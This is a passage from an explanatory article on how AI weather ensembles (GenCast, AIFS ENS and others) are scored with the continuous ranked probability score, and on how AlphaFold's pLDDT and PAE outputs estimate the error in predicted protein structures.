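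The same thing happens across a map. If the storm will drop 10 mm on one of two towns, a forecast that picks the wrong town is penalized twice, for predicting rain where none fell and for missing the rain that did. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Summed over both towns, the squared error averages 100 when the forecast picks one town, but is only 50 when it predicts 5 mm for each. As the lead time grows, more outcomes become possible and the forecast maps get blurrier.

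Averages can also distort quantities that users calculate from them, such as wind speed. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 10 metres per second from the west or from the east, the average wind is zero, even though a calm day is impossible. Price and colleagues found that GraphCast's forecasts substantially underestimated wind speed.

Running such a network from many starting points doesn't solve the problem, because every member is already close to an average. Price and colleagues tried this with GraphCast, using extra disturbances to increase the spread. The ensemble was still consistently overconfident and beat ECMWF's physics ensemble on only 27% of targets.

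### A score for the whole ensemble

To compare ensembles, forecasters commonly use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper scoring rule for quantities such as temperature or rainfall. Lower is better. For M members x(1) to x(M) and an outcome y,

CRPS = (1/M) Σ |x(j) − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σ Σ |x(j) − x(k)|

The first term is the average distance of the members from the outcome. The second is half the average distance between members, taken over every pair, including each member paired with itself.

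Suppose a forecast has two members, 0 mm and 10 mm, and 10 mm falls. The members are 10 mm and 0 mm from the outcome, an average of 5 mm. Pairing each member with itself and with the other gives four distances of 0, 10, 10 and 0 mm, which also average 5 mm. The score is the first average minus half the second, or 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 mm.

The next table scores four forecasts for the storm that brings either 0 or 10 mm.

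| Two members | CRPS if 0 mm falls | CRPS if 10 mm falls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 and 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 0 and 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The forecast that covers both possibilities gets the best average CRPS. The squared error of the ensemble's average is the same for this forecast as for the first two rows, because all three average 5 mm. But CRPS doesn't reward spread for its own sake. If 10 mm were certain, an ensemble with both members at 10 would score 0, better than the 2.5 for one with members at 0 and 10.

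With only one member, the second term is zero and the score is the distance between the forecast and the outcome. A forecasting centre can therefore compare a single AI forecast with a full ensemble on the same scale.

### Sampling possible weather: GenCast

GenCast, which Google DeepMind researchers described about a year after GraphCast, generates possible weather outcomes rather than their average. It uses diffusion, a technique behind many image generators, in which a network turns random noise into a realistic picture.

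1. The program takes the current weather and the weather 12 hours earlier.
2. It generates a global map of random noise.
3. The network refines the noise over several passes into a plausible change in the weather during the next 12 hours.
4. The program adds this change to the current weather.
5. It treats the result as the new current weather and repeats the process 30 times, to reach 15 days.
6. It starts again with fresh noise for each additional member.

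For the storm, if the network has learned well, about half the draws of noise lead to 0 mm and about half to 10 mm. None needs to give 5 mm. Price and colleagues illustrate this with Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019. GenCast's members predicted widely different tracks seven days before landfall, but by one day before, the tracks had converged on a small range.

Google DeepMind trained GenCast on weather from 1979 to 2018 and tested it on 2019, comparing its 50-member ensemble with ECMWF's 50-member ensemble. In the preprint, GenCast had a significantly better continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a measure of error in probabilistic forecasts, on 97.4% of 1,320 targets, and on 99.8% of those more than 36 hours ahead. *Nature* published the final version in December 2024. The largest gains, between 10% and 30%, were often in the first three to five days. Each member's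 15-day forecast took about 8 minutes on one of Google's specialised chips, and multiple chips can produce members in parallel.

Price and colleagues also estimated how much the forecasts would be worth to someone who weighs the cost of preparing against the loss from being unprepared. Their measure is 0 for someone who knows only the usual climate and 1 for someone with perfect forecasts. With the cyclone threshold of 1%, GenCast's value was 11% higher than ECMWF's one day ahead, 38% higher at three days and 106% higher at five. These figures are calculated for an ideal decision-maker and were not measured in real evacuations.

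The comparison has some weak points. Price and colleagues left rainfall out of the main results because they doubted the quality of their rainfall data. They scored each system against the reconstruction of the weather that matched its own starting data, so the reference data differed slightly between the two. ECMWF has also doubled the resolution of its ensemble since the test year. GenCast won on 97% of targets, so these differences are unlikely to reverse the overall result, but the test doesn't show how GenCast would have performed on live data. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), a later Google paper, tests its models in operational conditions.

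### Training on the score: the AIFS ensemble

ECMWF's researchers had also built a diffusion model, but for their operational ensemble they trained a network directly on CRPS. They call the family of models the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). In each training step, two copies of the network start from the same past weather but receive different random noise. The program scores their two forecasts together against what happened, then adjusts the weights that both copies share. Copies that ignored the noise would give identical forecasts and get no credit for spread, so the network learns to turn noise into realistic differences in the weather.

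Training with only two members needs a small change to the formula, which also pairs each member with itself. These pairs have a distance of zero, so with two members they halve the credit for spread. A version called the fair CRPS leaves them out. For members of 0 and 10 and an outcome of 10, the average error is 5 and the credit for spread is 5, so the fair CRPS is 5 − 5 = 0.

But the fair version gives a two-member forecast a perfect score whenever one member is exactly right, however wrong the other is, so members of 10 and 1,000 also score 0. Lang and colleagues therefore used a blend of 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS, which gives 0.125 for the first forecast and about 12.4 for the second.

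The network runs once for each six-hour step, whereas a diffusion model must run several times for each of its steps. Lang and colleagues' more detailed version, with grid points about 30 km apart, produced a 15-day ensemble member in about four minutes on one graphics chip. Training it took about a week on 128 chips. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) reports that this approach also gave more accurate forecasts than diffusion in tests, and that NVIDIA and Google DeepMind have since adopted it.

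CRPS is usually calculated separately for each place, so it can miss errors in how the weather at different places is related. Suppose two neighbouring wind farms are always windy or calm together, and each produces 100 megawatts on a windy day and nothing on a calm one. A good ensemble has half its members windy at both farms and half calm at both, so the total is 0 or 200 megawatts. A bad ensemble has half its members windy at only the first farm and half at only the second, so the total is always 100. Both ensembles get the same score at each farm, but the second is useless to a grid operator planning reserves for a calm day because it never predicts that total output will fall to zero.

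Researchers therefore also score totals and maximums over whole regions. In Price and colleagues' simplified test with 5,344 wind farm locations, GenCast's regional wind power forecasts had a CRPS about 20% better than ECMWF's for the first two days. The title of Google's later paper states that skilful joint forecasts can come "from marginals", meaning training on each quantity separately.

### Into daily use

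ECMWF released a single-forecast version of its AI model in February 2025, but said users would get much more value from the full range of scenarios. On 1 July 2025, it began running an AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, operationally alongside its physics ensemble. AIFS ENS produces 51 forecasts four times a day (ECMWF, 2025).

Lang and Magnusson compared the AI model with the physics ensemble over the year to March 2025. The AI model scored up to 25% better, and it was better for temperature near the ground at all lead times and for rainfall in the first half of the 15-day forecast. The physics ensemble was better for wind near the ground and for temperature high in the atmosphere.

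On 12 May 2026, ECMWF replaced AIFS ENS with a second version that also forecasts ocean waves and the tracks of tropical cyclones. Its training uses a "multi-scale" loss, which is relevant to the wind farm problem if, as the name suggests, it scores patterns of several sizes. ECMWF stopped its experimental runs of GraphCast on the same day.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced its own AI models in December 2025: a single-forecast model called AIGFS, an ensemble called AIGEFS, and a hybrid that combines the AI ensemble with NOAA's physics ensemble. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that NOAA made AIGFS by fine-tuning a Google DeepMind model. In early tests, the AI ensemble's forecasts stayed useful for 18 to 24 hours longer than the physics ensemble's, and the hybrid consistently beat both,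 according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025).

The hybrid may do better because a physics model is likely to make different mistakes from a network.

Google has put its forecasts into consumer products including Search, Gemini and Maps, according to *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (3 September 2026). Google's specification says that WeatherNext 3 has 64 ensemble members and starts a new forecast every hour, using live satellite images and ECMWF's estimate of the current weather. Google tells users to follow official warnings and never to rely on WeatherNext 3 as their only source when life or property is at stake.

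### Where the probabilities can still be wrong

The main fault of the first AI ensembles was under-dispersion, which newer ones have partly corrected. Lang and Magnusson say that AIFS ENS is over-dispersive for several quantities above the ground, meaning that its members differ by more than its errors justify. This is probably because it used the varied starting points of the physics ensemble, which makes larger errors and needs more spread.

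Lang and colleagues found that their model's rainfall forecasts lost their advantage over the physics ensemble after about eight days, probably because the model's ensemble members had become too similar. In the tropics, the model had less spread than the physics ensemble, but this isn't necessarily a fault because its error was smaller too.

Performance on rare extremes is harder to judge. In April 2025, Storm Hans dropped as much as 446 mm of rain in 24 hours on the southern Alps. ECMWF's physics ensemble and its AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, both gave early signs of an extreme event but underestimated the highest totals, AIFS ENS by more. Lang and Magnusson suggest that AIFS ENS's coarser grid, about 30 km against 9 km, was part of the reason. Two weeks later, AIFS ENS did better than the physics ensemble on a heatwave in France, but two cases can't show which system is generally better at extremes.

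Small ensembles can also miss rare events by chance, just as the 100 sampled scenes could in the driving example. In an ensemble of 1,000 members, about ten would show an event with a 1% probability, and AI has made ensembles of that size practical. But adding members from the same network doesn't help if the network can't forecast enough rain in the mountains.

Models also have few extreme events to learn from. Price and colleagues tested forecasts of heat so extreme that it occurs about once in seven years at a given place. Forty years of training data contain about six such events per place, though a network can also learn from similar events elsewhere. GenCast did better than ECMWF's ensemble on these extremes, but the test covered only one year.

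Climate change will make such events more common, and some will exceed anything in the training data. The comparisons above provide little evidence of how models will handle those, because the test period came within about a year of the latest training data. A physics model uses equations that still hold in a warmer atmosphere, although developers have tuned parts of it to past weather. A network has learned only from past weather, so the spread of its forecasts could be too narrow in unprecedented heat.

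Even a smaller shift made the forecasts worse when ECMWF tested the first AIFS ENS on starting data from an upgraded version of its physics model, so ECMWF had to introduce the upgrade and a new version of AIFS ENS on the same day. It found the problem in advance because it controls the physics model and compares results before each upgrade. It has no such warning of a gradual change in the climate, but regular retraining on recent years should reduce the effect.

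The AI models also start from a physics-based estimate of the current weather. *WeatherNext 3*, the paper on Google's model, notes that earlier AI systems inherited any biases in that estimate. If the estimate is wrong in the same way for every ensemble member, the ensemble's spread won't reveal the error.

### Why forecasters kept the probabilities

Meteorologists had scores for evaluating uncertainty before AI weather models existed. An AI model that gave one blurred forecast could beat other single forecasts, as GraphCast did, but it could not beat ECMWF's ensemble on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), one of those existing measures. On a typical image or language leaderboard, by contrast, adding probabilities would not have changed a model's rank.

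Forecasters also learn quickly whether their probabilities were right. The outcome of a 15-day forecast is known at thousands of places within 15 days, without paid annotators. By contrast, a hospital may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and a chatbot's developer may never learn whether an answer was correct. The US National Weather Service publishes plots comparing NOAA's AI ensembles with observations, and Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench* ranks AI and physics models every day. *TIGGE at 20* (Snell, 2026) describes an archive that has let researchers compare different centres' ensembles for two decades.

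Many users of weather forecasts know roughly what a mistake would cost them. A grid operator can estimate the cost of a power shortage and of the reserves that would prevent it, so it can use a 10% chance of calm weather to decide whether to buy them. People who ask a chatbot a question rarely supply such figures.

AI ensembles also take little computing power to run. TechSpot reports that one 16-day AIGFS forecast uses 0.3% of the computing power of NOAA's traditional model, not counting training, so about 330 AI forecasts would use as much as one traditional forecast. This made large ensembles attractive, but it can't be the main reason centres use them, since they had already run physics ensembles for thirty years.

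Despite these conditions, researchers built single-forecast models first, because squared error was easy to train on and single forecasts were easy to compare. But the conditions quickly exposed the weakness of these models and gave researchers a target for fixing it.

For the AI ensembles, the answer to the first of the four questions is yes for chance and partly yes for ignorance. Varied starting points represent ignorance of the current weather, but members that share one set of weights don't represent doubt about the network itself. The answer to the second question is clearly yes, because developers score the ensembles on their uncertainty and ECMWF also trained its network on that score. The answer to the third is yes for professional users, because ECMWF distributes the individual members and Google offers its full ensemble to approved customers, but someone who checks tomorrow's weather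 on a phone may still see one temperature.

The fourth depends on the user. Google's *WeatherNext 2*, an announcement of the previous model, says the company has helped weather agencies make decisions using a range of possible cyclones. The 1952 rule gives such agencies a threshold for acting, but when a mayor orders an evacuation at a 2% probability, the cyclone will usually go elsewhere.

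## Protein structure prediction: a model that reports its own expected error

Weather centres estimate uncertainty by comparing many forecasts. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's network for predicting protein shapes, has extra outputs that estimate the error in each part of a single prediction. Biologists use these estimates to decide which parts of a predicted structure to rely on.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists call residues. Most chains fold into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. By 2021 the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, held about 180,000 experimental structures, but researchers knew the sequences of almost 220 million proteins.

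AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's sequence, together with similar sequences from related proteins, and predicts the position of every atom except hydrogen. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports AlphaFold 2's results in CASP14, a blind test on unpublished structures. The model's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms (Å), less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 Å), compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method.

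### Learning to predict an error

The extra output for local errors uses the local distance difference test (LDDT), a score that is older than AlphaFold. *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* (2025) describes the calculation. For each residue, the test compares the distances to neighbours within 15 Å in the experimental structure with the same distances in the predicted structure. The score is the average of the percentages of distances that agree to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å.

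Suppose a residue has 20 such neighbours, and the prediction gets 8 of the distances right to within 0.5 Å, 13 to within 1 Å, 17 to within 2 Å and 18 to within 4 Å. The percentages are 40, 65, 85 and 90, and the score is their average, 70.

During training, the developers knew the true structures, so they could calculate this score for the network's predictions. They added a small network that takes the internal signals for each residue (384 numbers, according to *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*) and learns to predict which range the score will fall in. When a protein's structure is unknown, nobody can calculate the real score, but the small network can still estimate it as the predicted LDDT, or pLDDT, which runs from 0 to 100.

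LDDT can't show whether distant parts of a protein are correctly placed relative to each other, because it only checks distances between atoms that are within 15 Å of each other in the true structure. Many proteins have several domains, which are parts that fold independently. If two domains are really 60 Å apart, LDDT checks no distances between them, so a prediction that puts them side by side could still score 100.

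AlphaFold 2 therefore has another output, the predicted aligned error (PAE). The PAE for residues x and y is the expected distance, in ångströms, between the predicted and true positions of x when the two structures are aligned at y. A protein of 500 residues has 250,000 of these values. Varadi, Anyango and colleagues (2021), in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, note that swapping x and y can change the value, and that the scale stops at 31.75 Å. The same output gives the pTM, a single score from 0 to 1 for the overall arrangement of the chain.

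### Reading one structure

*PAE*, part of an EMBL-EBI course, uses the human protein mediator of DNA damage checkpoint protein 1 as an example. In AlphaFold's predicted structure, the protein's two domains appear close together. The pLDDT colours show how reliable the predicted shape of each domain is, but not whether the domains are actually close together.

To judge how the two domains are placed relative to each other, the reader needs the PAE plot, a square grid with the residues along both axes and darker green for smaller expected errors. The diagonal is always dark because it compares each residue with itself. The PAE in the areas that pair residues of one domain with residues of the other indicates that the placement of the domains is essentially random. A biologist who looked only at the picture of the predicted structure might plan an experiment to disrupt a contact that doesn't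 exist.

| pLDDT within the two domains | PAE between them | What the prediction supports |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The shape of each domain and their arrangement |
| High | High | The shape of each domain only |
| Low | High | Neither |

The predicted arrangement of domains can also be reliable when they are far apart in the sequence. In an example from Varadi and colleagues, the PAE is low between residues 1–500 and 1200–1700 of one protein, but high between either region and the stretch connecting them.

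### How well the scores match real errors

Jumper and colleagues tested the scores on 10,795 protein chains with structures newer than any in the training data. The line that best fitted the results was

real LDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

A chain with a pLDDT of 80 therefore had a real score of about 79 on average. The correlation was 0.76, so pLDDT accounted for about 58% of the variation in real accuracy. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) found a correlation of 0.73 across 2.8 million individual residues. The scores are thus nearly right on average but can be well off for a particular residue.

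Both of these tests came from AlphaFold's developers. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) ran an independent check in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*. They compared 102 predictions with electron density maps, which come from X-ray experiments and show where a protein's atoms are. They also measured how far the predicted backbone atoms were from their positions in the published structures.

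| pLDDT | Median error | Errors over 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in two different crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Errors rise steadily as pLDDT falls, so the score is informative. But one in ten residues in the top band was misplaced by more than 2 Å, twice the rate found when comparing two crystal structures of the same protein. Only 2% of the residues had a pLDDT below 70, so the figures for that band are less certain.

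The table applies a stricter test than the one AlphaFold 2 trained on. Terwilliger and colleagues superimposed whole structures, so a correctly shaped domain in the wrong place counts as an error, even though pLDDT doesn't measure placement. When they corrected for shifted domains and gradual distortion in a larger set of 215 structures, the median difference fell from 1.0 to 0.4 Å, which was also the median for pairs of crystals after the same correction.

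The predictions still contained local mistakes. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of the side chains (the atoms that stick out from the backbone) pointed in a different direction than in the published structure, and at least 7% clearly contradicted the experimental data. For pairs of crystals, the figures were 6% and 2%. In one protein, the predicted backbone did not fit the experimental map over six consecutive residues, all with a pLDDT above 90.

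### From colours to decisions

Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues explain that biologists need a score for each residue because a full protein chain usually contains well-predicted domains joined by flexible linkers, and a single score for the whole chain wouldn't show which parts to use. Experimental structures covered 17% of the residues in human proteins. In the team's predictions for nearly all of those proteins, 58% of residues had a pLDDT above 70, which usually means the backbone is correct, and 36% had a pLDDT above 90, which means most side chains should be correct too.

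The public database, which holds more than 200 million predictions, colours each residue by its pLDDT: dark blue above 90, light blue from 70 to 90, yellow from 50 to 70 and orange below 50. Every downloaded structure includes the scores in the column that experimental files use for the B-factor, a measure of how blurred an atom's position is, so existing software can display them. A high number in that column means a less certain position in an experimental file but a more certain one in a prediction.

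Crystallographers use the scores to solve new structures. X-ray data alone don't determine a structure, and a good initial guess supplies the missing information. *An outlook on structural biology after AlphaFold* describes software that trims a prediction and splits it into domains before fitting it to the data. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, AlphaFold predictions worked as the initial guess for 208 of 215 structures where earlier guesses had probably failed.

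Drug researchers also check the scores before relying on a binding site. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues examined DGAT2, an enzyme involved in making body fat and a possible target for treating liver disease. They found a pocket with a median pLDDT of 93.7 and fitted a known inhibitor into it by computer. But a high score doesn't guarantee the details that such a fit depends on. Terwilliger and colleagues looked at 733 residues singled out for discussion in the publications on their structures. They found that 7% had side chains that contradicted the data, the same rate as for other residues. *Unlocking the secrets of SARS-CoV-2 nsp3* (2026) uses the predictions less ambitiously, to decide where to cut a large viral protein into pieces that might crystallise.

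AlphaFold also uses its confidence scores to rank candidate structures. AlphaFold 2 runs five separately trained networks and keeps the prediction with the highest score. For antibodies, the developers of its successor, AlphaFold 3, ranked 5,000 candidates, five from each of 1,000 random starting points. The optimiser's curse applies here as it does to an agent's estimated values. The highest score among 5,000 candidates is likely to be too high, even if it belongs to the best structure.

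Jumper and colleagues also used the network's confidence estimates to create training data. They had an early version of the network predict about 350,000 structures, kept a high-confidence subset, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and experimental structures. This made the new network considerably more accurate.

### Disorder and ignorance

Some proteins, and long stretches of many others, are intrinsically disordered, meaning they have no fixed shape. One estimate puts 37% to 50% of residues in human proteins in this category. EMBL-EBI's *pLDDT* gives two possible reasons for a score below 50. Either the region is disordered, or it has a definite shape but AlphaFold 2 lacks the information to predict it. The score alone doesn't distinguish between them. The first resembles aleatoric uncertainty, because more data would not reveal a single shape that doesn't exist, while the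 second is epistemic.

The number of related sequences provides some evidence. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy drops substantially with fewer than about 30, and *Present Impact of AlphaFold2 Revolution on Structural Biology* notes that pLDDT drops along a chain where fewer sequences align. But disordered regions also tend to vary more between species, so having few matching sequences isn't conclusive.

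Low pLDDT scores nevertheless identify disorder well. On a standard test, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.897 by treating low pLDDT as a prediction of disorder, which was competitive with the best specialised program. They got 0.921 with another AlphaFold output, trained to predict whether a residue would be visible in an experimental structure. They caution that some low-scoring regions take a definite shape only when attached to another protein.

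High scores can also mislead in such cases. The human protein 4E-BP2 is disordered on its own and forms a helix when it binds its partner. AlphaFold 2 predicts the helix with high confidence even when the partner is absent. EMBL-EBI points out that the bound structure was in the training data. The network learned to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, so a high pLDDT means the prediction should match a structure of that kind, not necessarily the protein's usual state in a cell.

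### Invented order in AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, drugs and other molecules, generates structures by diffusion, the technique GenCast uses for weather. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) explain in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that each sample has sharp local detail even where the positions are uncertain. The model can therefore produce a compact structure for a disordered region, which has no fixed structure. To reduce this, they added predictions from an earlier AlphaFold model to the training data, because that model usually represents disordered regions as long, loose loops.

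Diffusion also made it harder to train the confidence scores. Each training step removes noise only once, so it doesn't produce a finished structure whose error the extra output could be trained to predict. The developers therefore generated complete structures during training, in fewer and larger steps than usual, and calculated the errors in those structures.

*Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (Gopalan and Narayanan, 2025) compared AlphaFold 3's predictions for 72 mostly disordered proteins with a database of experimental findings, counting a residue as ordered if its pLDDT was above 70. The predictions disagreed with the database for 32% of residues, and the paper classed 22% of all residues as hallucinations.

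That 22% probably overstates how often AlphaFold 3 predicts order that isn't there. It includes ordered residues with low scores, where the model may have had too little information. For 45 of the proteins, the database didn't record whether disordered regions fold under some conditions, so some of the predicted structure may be real under those conditions. The sample was small, and Gopalan and Narayanan say that a single cut-off of 70 can mislead.

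They also made 15 predictions per protein from different random starting points, and the pLDDT scores hardly changed. Repeating the prediction and comparing scores would therefore not have exposed the mistakes. They did not compare the predicted shapes, which may have differed more.

### Compared with inference over weights

A trained error output needs far less computation than a Bayesian neural network and doesn't require choosing a prior over millions of weights. AlphaFold 2 computes a protein's structure and the scores for it in the same run, which takes about a minute on one GPU for a protein of 384 residues.

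However, developers can train this output only on errors they can measure. Each training example needs a known structure, and the Protein Data Bank contains only proteins whose structures researchers have managed to determine. If a new protein leads to a kind of mistake that was absent or rare in training, the confidence score may not fall. Language models trained to predict their own accuracy have a similar weakness on unfamiliar topics. Averaging over weights is meant to cover such cases, but Bayesian neural networks have often failed to do so in practice.

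AlphaFold 2's five networks could have served as a small ensemble, since the developers deliberately varied their random starting weights and some of their inputs. The standard procedure selects the networks' most confident prediction and doesn't report how much their predictions differ.

For AlphaFold 2, the answer to the first three of the four questions is yes, although, on the first, pLDDT combines protein disorder and model uncertainty in one number. The developers trained the network to estimate its errors and checked the estimates against new structures, which satisfies the second. The database gives users the scores with every prediction, which satisfies the third.

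The answer to the fourth is yes when software trims a prediction or a laboratory applies a cut-off. It is less certain when a person looks at the picture, because even the orange regions have exact coordinates. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues tell readers not to interpret long regions with a pLDDT below 50 as structures.
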